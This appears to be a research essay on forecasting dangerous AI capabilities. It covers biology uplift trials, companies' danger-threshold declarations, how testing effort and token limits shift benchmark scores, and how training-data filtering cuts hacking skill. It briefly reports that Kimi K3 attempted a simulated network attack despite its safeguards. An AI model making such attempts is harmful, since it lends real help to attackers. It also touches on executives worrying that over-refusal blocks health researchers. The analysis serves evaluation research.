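We cannot tell from people's own reports how much time AI saves them now. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times, since people also use AI for quick tasks that matter little. They also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, although the developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI at about that time. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap between people's estimates and measured results, reported the smallest gains of any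 group.

A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids both problems by giving everyone the same task and some form of AI. People had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot, and it did not compare either group with people working without AI. But if newer models make as much difference to beginners in a laboratory, the 7% forecast for a 2026 repeat of the Active Site trial is probably too low.

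### *AI 2027* and the speed of AI research

The *AI 2027* scenario also overestimated how much AI would help with AI research in 2025. It predicted that AI would make the software side of that research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it concluded that this speed-up was behind schedule, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the scenario.

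The AI Futures Project overestimated how much existing models helped researchers. As with the forecasts of hacking and virology tests, much of the error was about the present rather than the future, but it was in the opposite direction. The help researchers get from models is also harder to check than test results, because no one publishes a leaderboard for it. The project cited METR's first developer trial and a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff reported a median twofold speed-up in coding. Even if the staff's reports were accurate, research as a whole would speed up by much less, because researchers must also wait for computing power to run their experiments.

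The scenario's figure no longer looks clearly too high. The project's latest timelines are based on a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, a figure that comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If AI accounts for 80% of that acceleration, on a simple reading AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, close to the scenario's 1.9.

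But the estimate is very uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the overall figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The twofold figure applies only to well-defined tasks.

### Why forecasters expected too much help

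The most obvious explanation for the laboratory result, that manual skill is hard to learn from text, seems incomplete. Both groups in the Active Site trial did name YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But AI seemed to help most with growing cells, which takes careful handling and a trained eye. It did not help with DNA assembly, which depends more on choosing the right sequences and materials, and the models often got these wrong. People in the AI group requested their first materials sooner than those in the internet group, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. On this task, at least, bad advice was a problem before people began the manual work.

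A different kind of unwritten knowledge mattered in METR's developer trial. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years and said that the models did not know undocumented details of the code. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. The developers already had the experience that AI lacked, so it had less to add. Beginners in a laboratory have no such experience, so the two results support different versions of this explanation.

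People may also have used the models badly. The clearest evidence is that, in the computer-based study, models working alone often beat beginners who were using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, while beginners using them scored 25.3%. Many beginners would have done better to copy the model's answer. In the laboratory study, about 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. METR's developers who already had experience with the main AI tool were slowed down about as much as the others. More practice alone might therefore not have closed the gap, though neither study measured how well people used the tools.

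The best-supported explanation is that tests leave out the hardest steps. The experts who wrote the Virology Capabilities Test questions had already worked out what to ask, whereas a beginner has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, judge the answer and act on it. In software, Becker and colleagues report that AI agents could often write the core of a solution but left out tests and documentation that the projects required. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

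When success requires every step, a forecast that leaves out one hard step can be far too high, even if the forecaster is right that AI helps with most laboratory tasks. In the Active Site trial, only 16% of the AI group assembled the DNA correctly, so no more than 16% could have completed all three tasks. Reaching the median forecast of 27% would have required AI to help with DNA assembly.

The same thing happens in companies. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms and found that AI agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but that the firms' output did not rise to match. Colleagues still had to review the code, and they took longer and sent more of it back. The firms chose when to adopt AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it covers far more people than METR's developer study.

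Some of the overestimate may have nothing to do with AI. Hong and colleagues point to research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments. People usually run a trial because they have reason to expect an effect, and forecasters may treat the trial's existence as evidence of one. That would help explain why virologists, economists, machine learning experts and the Active Site trial's own planners all overestimated how much AI would help. Forecasts of a study in which AI helped a lot would be a good test of this idea. Zhang and colleagues ran such a study, but nobody seems to have collected forecasts of its results.

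## Forecasts that a developer would declare a danger threshold reached

A developer can declare that a model has reached a danger threshold before anyone has measured how much the model helps people. A forecaster of such a declaration has to predict the model's ability, how the threshold will be worded when the developer decides, and how the developer will act on uncertain evidence. An error in any one of these predictions can make the forecast wrong.

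Let T mean that a model really has the ability a threshold describes, and D that the developer declares the threshold reached. If the wording stays the same:

P(D) = P(T) × P(D if T) + (1 − P(T)) × P(D if not T)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that a model has the dangerous ability, and a 90% chance that the company would declare the threshold reached if it does. If the company never makes precautionary declarations, the forecast of a declaration should be 13.5%. If there is a 30% chance that the company would make one for a model without the ability, the forecast should be 39%. Two people who agree about the model could therefore differ by 25.5 points because they disagree about the company.

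### Four questions about OpenAI's risk levels

Respondents to the AI Digest survey, which produced the Cybench forecasts, also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings in four areas by the end of 2025. At the time, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in each area, based on what they could do without safeguards.

| Area | Rise in rating | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
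|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | – |

The mean Brier score of the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. This is very weak evidence about the respondents' skill, because even if the three medians had been exactly the right probabilities and the events independent, all three would have happened about 12% of the time. The score also depends heavily on the weapons question. If that question had resolved "no", the mean would have been 0.12, which is fairly good.

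The question asked whether OpenAI would report a system as having a high score in its combined weapons category. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues planned to leave it unresolved because OpenAI had just replaced that category with a narrower one for biology and chemistry. Epoch AI later listed the answer as yes, although OpenAI said only that it was treating its ChatGPT agent as high. Counting that as a yes is reasonable, but a stricter judge could have voided the question.

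Nine people also answered this question on the forecasting site Metaculus (*Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, 2024). The community forecast was 40%, with a range from 25% to 65%. At another time the site showed 10%. With so few people taking part, neither number is much of a check on the survey.

The cybersecurity and autonomy questions had clearer answers. OpenAI's Deep Research agent reached medium in cybersecurity and its o3-mini model reached medium in autonomy, both before mid-April. If each rating had the same chance of rising every month, the median forecasts implied only about a one-in-five chance of a rise that soon. So even the forecasts that correctly put the chance of a rise above 50% may have been too cautious about timing, though two early results at one company are weak evidence of that.

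Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a medium rating did not restrict a model's release, but the company could release a model rated high only after safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to medium. OpenAI later dropped the low and medium levels, saying they had played no operational part in its work.

The weapons forecast may have been so low partly because respondents expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a higher risk. Epoch AI gave this explanation a small role, since the same reluctance would have affected every area. But respondents had more reason to expect reluctance where a higher rating would bring restrictions. They gave 30% and 40% to the two rises to high, and 60% and 65% to the two rises to medium. They may have thought that high was further away, but the pattern is also consistent with their considering the restrictions OpenAI would face.

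### OpenAI rewrote the thresholds during the forecast year

In April 2025, three months after the survey closed, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* that changed the definition of "high" for biological weapons in several ways.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | Anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
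| What they could create | A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | A known biological or chemical threat |
| Compared with what | Not stated | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| Another way to reach high | Helping an expert develop a novel threat | None |

The last change made the threshold, as written, harder to reach. It probably made no difference to the survey, because many respondents had argued that models would not help develop truly novel threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right.

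Fixing the comparison at 2021 probably mattered more, because small gains from successive models then add up. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the one before it, every gain might look too small to count, even if the gains together passed the threshold.

Neither version specifies how many novices the model must help. A model could fit the definition whether it enabled one determined beginner in a thousand or half of all biology students, so forecasters had to guess how many OpenAI would require. They also could not have determined OpenAI's decision from test scores alone. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, then weighs the results with all the other evidence and can ask for further study before it recommends a decision. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation.

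OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework because it had narrowed its definition of severe harm to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and concluded that persuasion did not fit. The removal voided the question for reasons unrelated to how persuasive the models were. Forecasters had some warning that the framework could change, because in 2023 OpenAI had called its levels speculative and promised to keep refining them.

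### What the companies said when they added safeguards

OpenAI gave plenty of notice that a biological declaration was coming, but only after the survey's respondents had made their forecasts. In its report on Deep Research, it wrote that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. In April it judged that o3 was still below the high threshold, although o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. In June, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that the company expected some of o3's successors to reach the threshold (Fortune, 2025). Anyone able to update a forecast that spring would have had good reason to go well above 30%.

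The declaration came on July 17, with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs. The test results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) were mixed:

- On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates, who scored 42%.
- On questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, it beat the 63% that marks the 80th percentile of experts with doctorates, but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus.
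- On virology troubleshooting, it did no better than older models.

SecureBio also tested the agent and found it roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that require finding and combining several sources. On ten very hard questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so this comparison favours the agent.

Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse dangerous requests. They thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for graduate students with laboratory experience. But they found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. They also thought beginners would still need practical skill and judgment.

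OpenAI acknowledged that none of this showed that the agent met the threshold. It argued that its earlier models had already been close, and that several minor improvements could together move a model past the threshold. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said that even without proof of the danger, releasing the agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI gave the same precautionary reason for its treatment of GPT-5 in August.

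Anthropic had acted two months earlier, under a rule that explicitly requires precaution. The company must adopt stronger protections if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Claude Opus 4 met the second condition, so Anthropic released it with AI Safety Level 3 protections, after ruling out the need for the next level.

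The timing of Anthropic's declaration also depended on engineering. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) says the company started preparing the protections while its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, so that it could test and improve them before they became necessary. A company whose protections are ready can declare a threshold reached on weaker evidence than one that would have to delay a release. Forecasters of declarations would therefore have done well to ask how far along the protections were.

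Google DeepMind also released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes all three companies' measures as proactive. Their models may have become worrying at about the same time, or the first company to act may have made it easier for the others to follow. In either case, the three declarations in one year are not independent signs that models had become dangerous.

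A company can also withdraw a declaration. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in the fall of 2025, although employees kept finding problematic answers. Executives reportedly did not want the models to refuse so often that they blocked health researchers. This should not change the survey's answer, since OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT agent as high. But asking whether a company will make this declaration by December can give a different answer from asking whether the declaration will still stand in December.

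### How precaution brings the date forward

Suppose a model's ability a rises by g points a year on some scale, the threshold is at c, and testing leaves an uncertainty of m points in either direction. A company that waits for proof declares the threshold reached when even the lowest plausible value is above it:

a − m ≥ c

A company that acts on doubt declares it when the highest plausible value is above it:

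a + m ≥ c

The precautionary declaration comes 2m / g years earlier, where m is the uncertainty and g is the yearly rise in ability. If the threshold is 60, the uncertainty is 10 points and ability rises by 20 points a year, the cautious company declares the threshold reached at 50 and the other does so at 70, a year later. The model's ability passes 60 halfway between those dates. Anthropic requires a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold, which adds a safety margin. A margin of 5 points would make the declaration another three months earlier.

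In this example, someone who correctly predicted when models would gain the ability would seem six months too late if judged by the cautious company's declaration. A forecaster can therefore appear to have underestimated AI progress despite predicting it correctly.

Better tests would reduce m and delay the precautionary declaration, even if the models stayed the same. If models improve faster, the gap between the two dates shrinks because the result is in doubt for less time.

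### How declared danger and measured help can disagree

Epoch AI concluded from the biology outcome that the survey's respondents had underestimated how much language models could help people create weapons. Yet people who forecast the results of the Active Site trial overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory. These findings are harder to reconcile because the trial's participants could use Claude Opus 4, the first model that Anthropic released under its stronger protections. The trial's results came out in 2026, long after the companies had made their decisions.

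The two findings are compatible, mainly because a company that acts on doubt needs much less evidence than a forecaster who predicts a large effect. The trial was precise enough to cast doubt on the large effect that forecasters expected, but not to rule out a smaller one. For example, a developer could not have used it to rule out that AI might enable five more beginners in every hundred to complete the task, which would be alarming if the task were making a weapon.

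Developers also worry about a different sort of person from the typical study participant. The experts who tested ChatGPT agent thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice, and most undergraduates who sign up for a study are probably not like that. If AI makes the difference for only one beginner in a hundred, a trial with 77 people in its AI group has a 46% chance of including no such person in that group. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it, and a developer could use it to dismiss almost any reassuring result.

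How much AI helps also depends on the kind of work. In experiments, the same generation of models helped beginners much more with written virology questions than with laboratory work. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with the model scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. That was below the fivefold increase Anthropic had set as the level that would indicate significant danger, but the company still could not rule out that the model needed stronger protections. OpenAI's case for its declaration also rested mostly on written answers and computer tasks. Someone who expected AI to help a lot with planning and very little with laboratory work would have been roughly right about both.

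The outcome therefore doesn't fully support Epoch AI's interpretation. The respondents gave too low a probability to a declaration, but this does not show that they were wrong about uplift. They might have been right that models could not yet help a novice enough to matter, and wrong about what OpenAI would do when it wasn't sure. Epoch AI supports its interpretation with a study in which superforecasters and biologists underestimated AI, apparently the Forecasting Research Institute's virology survey. In that survey, a test score surprised people. Epoch AI also judges that GPT-5.2, a later model, seems to have met the 2023 definition of "high". It may be right, but there seems to be no published laboratory trial of GPT-5.2.

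*AI 2027* predicted that an AI system in late 2025 would "offer substantial help to terrorists designing bioweapons". Whether this was right depends on the evidence used. Judged by the companies' declarations, the predicted date was about right or a few months too late. The Active Site trial gives the forecast little support but could not settle whether it was correct.

### Threshold judgments in 2026

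OpenAI later applied the high level to hacking. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, published in March 2026, describes OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had placed ChatGPT agent below that level. The agent did not get very far without help in a simulated attack on an online retailer.

The 2025 revision may have made this level easier to reach. The 2023 definition called for attacks on hardened targets using scarce, valuable flaws, such as one that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner. The 2025 definition requires only that a model automate either attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws. A 2024 forecast of when OpenAI would declare high capability in hacking would therefore have used a different definition from the one OpenAI applied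 in 2026.

OpenAI still said it was "treating" its later GPT-5.5 Instant as high in both biology and cybersecurity. When a company already treats its leading models as high, forecasting that it will do the same for the next one takes little skill, so the informative forecasts are now about the level above high.

Anthropic has a lower threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons that already exist in some form, and a higher one for help with novel weapons. *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. Two months later, Anthropic judged that a more advanced model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that this kind of testing would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

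An outside assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), similarly found that OpenAI's newest flagship remained highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up. SecureBio did not test the model against Anthropic's higher threshold, so its finding supports the judgment about Mythos 5.2 only indirectly.

Companies' early declarations in 2025 that models had reached a threshold may not predict how they will act at the higher level. When OpenAI treats a model as high, it must add safeguards but can still release the model. When it treats a model as critical, the next level, it must halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be adequate. A company has much more to lose from a precautionary declaration at that level, and may want much stronger evidence before making one.

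## How testing effort changes the score that a forecast is judged by

Developers base their threshold declarations partly on test scores, and many forecasts are judged by the same scores. A model's score also depends on how testers elicit its capabilities, so a forecaster can correctly predict those capabilities and still get the score wrong.

### Separating capability from effort

The two parts are easiest to separate in log-odds:

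ln(score / (1 − score)) = c + e

Here c is the model's capability and e is the testers' effort, measured from some standard setup. Solving for the score gives an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + e)))

The score depends only on the sum of the model's strength and the thoroughness of the test, so a reader cannot tell from one result whether a strong model had a weak test or a weaker model had a thorough one.

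Suppose a model scores 33% on a hacking test, and a forecaster expects next year's model to do better by 1 in log-odds, which means a score of 57%. Even if the forecaster is exactly right about the new model's ability, its measured score will still depend on how much effort the testers put in.

| Change in testing effort | Score | Pace ratio in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 1.0 |
| Up by 1.2 | 82% | 2.0 |
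| Down by 0.5 | 45% | 0.5 |

When the capability forecast is right, the pace ratio in log-odds is:

1 + (change in e) / (change in c)

Low testing effort does not affect a forecast's score if it stays equally low, because the change in e is then zero. A one-off change in effort matters most over short periods, when capability has had less time to rise. An increase of 1.2 in effort gives a ratio of 2.2 if capability rises by 1, but only 1.3 if capability rises by 4.

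### The same model at 33% and 62%

Pimpale and colleagues, who made the statistical forecasts for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, tested models with a deliberately simple setup. Each model had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and could use up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with this setup, while the best public system known to use the same model solved 62.2%. Such systems typically use more computing time on each problem and include instructions written for the benchmark, such as how to isolate the bug and write tests.

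The two scores are −0.71 and 0.50 in log-odds, so the better setup raised the score by about 1.2. The choice of setup affected the forecast date even more. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% around March 2026 with the best setups and in January 2028 with the simple one.

The gap was much smaller for hacking than for coding. Their Cybench forecasts for January 2026 were 55% with the simple setup and 66% with the best setups, a difference of 0.46 in log-odds. The equivalent coding forecasts were 54% and 87%, a difference of 1.7. They thought this was probably because people had put far less effort into getting high scores on Cybench.

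If they were right, Cybench scores could rise further through better testing alone. Adding the 1.2 from coding to the simple forecast of 55% gives 80%, close to the actual score of 82% at the end of 2025. This may be a coincidence, since Anthropic had also worked on its models' hacking skills, and the outdated starting score already explains much of the error. Testing the later models with the 2025 setup would show how much of the rise came from better testing, but nobody seems to have published that comparison.

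Weak tests are most likely to mislead forecasters when a benchmark is new. The first scores often come from simple setups, and forecasters treat them as the state of the art. Other testers then find better setups, so scores rise faster than the models improve. But on an older benchmark, if better setups raised past scores and testers have run out of easy improvements, extending the trend gives a forecast that is too high. This may have contributed to the overestimates on SWE-bench Verified, along with its faulty questions.

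The rules of a forecast question can set part of the testing effort. For SWE-bench Verified, Binksmith and colleagues accepted only scores from a single attempt, because programmers at work usually cannot check their answers against hidden tests like the benchmark's. For RE-Bench, they allowed many attempts if the total cost was lower than paying people to do the work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's starting score of 0.61 came from the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each task. Under either rule, testers could still improve their prompts and tools.

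### The AI Security Institute's token limit

AISI's published time horizons for hacking come from tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI kept the limit because, without it, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

AISI later estimated horizons at higher token limits with a different statistical method. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increases the best models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time AISI had estimated. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes a person only about 12 hours.

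Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a constant token limit can affect the trend, which it would not do in the formula above, where capability and effort simply add. AISI found that the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. Older models fail most long tasks anyway, so the limit lowers their scores only a little, but a newer model may run out of tokens on a task it could have finished. For example, AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" would take a person about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

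The token limit therefore makes progress look slower, as well as each model look weaker. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A forecaster who started from the correct 50-million-token horizon but used the growth rate from the 2.5-million-token tests would have a pace ratio of about 1.6 in doublings.

Many attackers could afford more than 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run at the 50-million-token limit at about $10, and the maximum below $60. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size costs more. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That increase is 2.1 in log-odds, which is larger than the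 difference between the two SWE-bench Verified setups.

There is no agreed standard for how hard testers should try. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would make. It also notes that testers can always find some way to improve a model's performance, and leaves open how much effort is appropriate. If forecasters are asked what AI will be able to do but aren't given a specific test and budget, they have to guess how hard testers will try.

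### Refusals and filtered training data

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a refusal usually counts as a failure. If a model could solve a share s of the tasks but refuses a share r of them, chosen without regard to difficulty, its score is:

(1 − r) × s

A model that could solve 80% of the tasks in a test but refuses a quarter of those scores 60%. If its successor could solve 90% but refuses half of those, the score falls to 45% even though the successor is more capable.

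Testers can avoid this problem by using harmless questions that require similar knowledge. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) uses multiple-choice questions of this kind and records which answer the model assigns the highest probability, instead of relying on what it writes. This method can measure knowledge but not performance on a long hacking task, because the model has to act.

Refusals probably explain little of the error in the hazard forecasts with known outcomes. Participants in the Active Site trial used models without the usual biology filters, and the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out openly hazardous material. Some models also attempt dangerous tasks with their safeguards on. AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that safeguards did not stop Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, from trying to attack a simulated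 network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models, so the gap reflects ability more than willingness.

Filtering the training data lowers the capability itself. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had not set out to teach its models to hack, but traced the ability to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, giving it the source code, a short hint and three attempts at each task.

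A version trained without this filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that K3 had solved 33.3%. A forecaster who predicted 90.5% but did not anticipate the filtering would have a pace ratio of 0.83 in points or 0.73 in log-odds, because the filtering cancelled 17% of the improvement in points, or 27% in log-odds.

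Hacking improved quickly despite the filtering, with the score rising by almost 48 points. On one of Moonshot's own coding tests, the score rose only from 56% to 61% between the two models, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gains are not directly comparable.

One company's filtering also has less effect on a forecast of the best score by any company than on a forecast of that company's own score. Constantin reports that, according to Moonshot, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. Moonshot's filtering therefore lowered the highest of these open-model scores by about five points and its own score by nearly ten. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a determined user could train it further on the kind of material that Moonshot removed and might raise its score above 81%.

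### General tests depend on the setup too

ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games without instructions to test reasoning, not dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it in November 2026, but only with a special setup, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

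On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the special setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar gap in scores for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the special one. The standard score rose by less than eight points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while switching to the special setup added about 37 points for the earlier model and about 30 for the later one.

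GPT-6 Astra scored higher on the special setup even though its best run there cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 on the standard one. On the standard setup, its score rose from 17.5% to 62.7% as testers raised the reasoning setting from low to maximum, while on the special setup it scored above 96% at every setting. Testing effort therefore includes the choice of setup as well as the amount spent. OpenAI used the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement, so a forecast question that relied on that announcement would have had a very different answer from one that specified the standard setup.

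McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful comparison across subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models much larger token budgets on five general benchmarks and let them submit repeated answers. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the highest that testers typically use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget | Larger budget | Average gain |
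|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench | Software | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics result comes from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 hacking tasks, but did not calculate a comparable gain. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. All six models on Terminal-Bench were also still improving at 10 million tokens, so continued improvement at the largest budget is not limited to hacking.

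Effort can still matter for coding, despite the small gains on the software tests. Typical budgets for those tests are already large, and AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. This fits Pimpale and colleagues' explanation for the small Cybench gap, that testers had already worked much harder on coding than on hacking.

On HealthBench, by contrast, the typical budget is tiny, but a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing to the score. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack, and less when it gets little feedback. If so, extra computing should help with hacking as it does with mathematics and coding, but may help little with written biology questions, as with medical ones. McFadyen and colleagues did not test dangerous biology,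 so this is a guess.

On this evidence, elicitation affects scores for hazardous capabilities and general skills in similar ways. Hazard forecasts can still turn out too high or too low if testers change their methods between the forecast and the result. Forecasts of hacking ability were especially at risk of being too low because people had made little effort to raise Cybench scores by early 2025, and AISI later found large gains from bigger budgets.

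Measured uplift is a special case because the user is part of the setup. On the molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone beat beginners using them by about 1.1 in log-odds, nearly as much as the difference between the two SWE-bench Verified setups. A forecaster who relied on the models' own scores would therefore have overestimated how well the beginners would do. Testers can raise a token limit, but if they coach the beginners or question the models for them, the trial no longer measures what beginners can do with the models unaided.

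## Whether correcting for past underestimates would improve hazard forecasts

Forecasters have underestimated AI in mathematics so often that it is tempting to raise forecasts of hacking and biology as well. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. AI systems' dangerous skills rise with their general ability.
2. Forecasters underestimate how fast general ability rises.
3. The outcome that settles a hazard forecast measures the AI system's skill.

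If all three are true, hazard forecasts will tend to be too low or too late, and forecasters should move them higher or earlier.

### Dangerous skills and general ability

The main evidence for the first premise is that models good at one test tend to be good at others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared the scores of 77 open models on standard benchmarks. The weighted average of the scores that best captured the differences between models explained nearly 80% of the variance. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found almost the same share, 79.4%, using twelve benchmarks and 96 configurations of much newer models. Neither study included a test designed to measure a dangerous capability, but *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of weapons-related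 knowledge, also rise strongly with general ability.

Part of the 80% comes from the passage of time, because scores on two unrelated tests will correlate if both rise every year. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date lowered that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. That is still a large share, so models released around the same time also seem to differ in general ability.

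A bigger problem is that the 80% describes differences between models, not errors in forecasts. Suppose a model's score on a test, in suitable units, is:

x = g + s

Here g is general ability and s is whatever is specific to that test. As an invented example, let g have a standard deviation of 2 and s a standard deviation of 1 among models released over several years, and let the two be independent. General ability then explains 4/5, or 80%, of the variance in scores. Someone forecasting a year ahead already knows roughly how good models are, so their typical error about g might be only 0.5, while their typical error about s is still 1. General ability then explains only 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the variance in forecast errors. One factor can therefore explain most of the variance in scores even when forecasters' errors about hacking and mathematics are mostly unrelated.

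Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives some evidence of a second, smaller factor: being good at tasks where a model has to act, but bad at vision and mathematics. Hacking tests require a model to act, so a company whose models are strong in this way could beat a hacking forecast without beating a mathematics one. The 2025 Cybench result, which came from an Anthropic model, fits this explanation, but the second factor was only borderline significant.

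According to *FUSE* (2026), general scientific proficiency in chemistry and biology overstates models' knowledge of hazards. Models' accuracy was up to 16.8 points lower on a subset of questions chosen for greater relevance to misuse than on the full bank of 3,773 questions. The gap alone is a weak objection to the correction, because if it stays the same from one model to the next, hazardous knowledge is still rising as fast as general knowledge.

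### Do forecasters still underestimate general ability?

Forecasts for mathematics and general knowledge made in 2021 and 2022 were clearly too low, but the record since then is mixed. The AI Digest survey's respondents and the AI Futures Project both expected too much progress on coding in 2025. In 2026, 143 forecasters on Metaculus expected the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, to reach 164 by the end of April, but it reached 159. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, according to a September 2026 data insight from Epoch AI, so the forecast was too high by about four months of progress.

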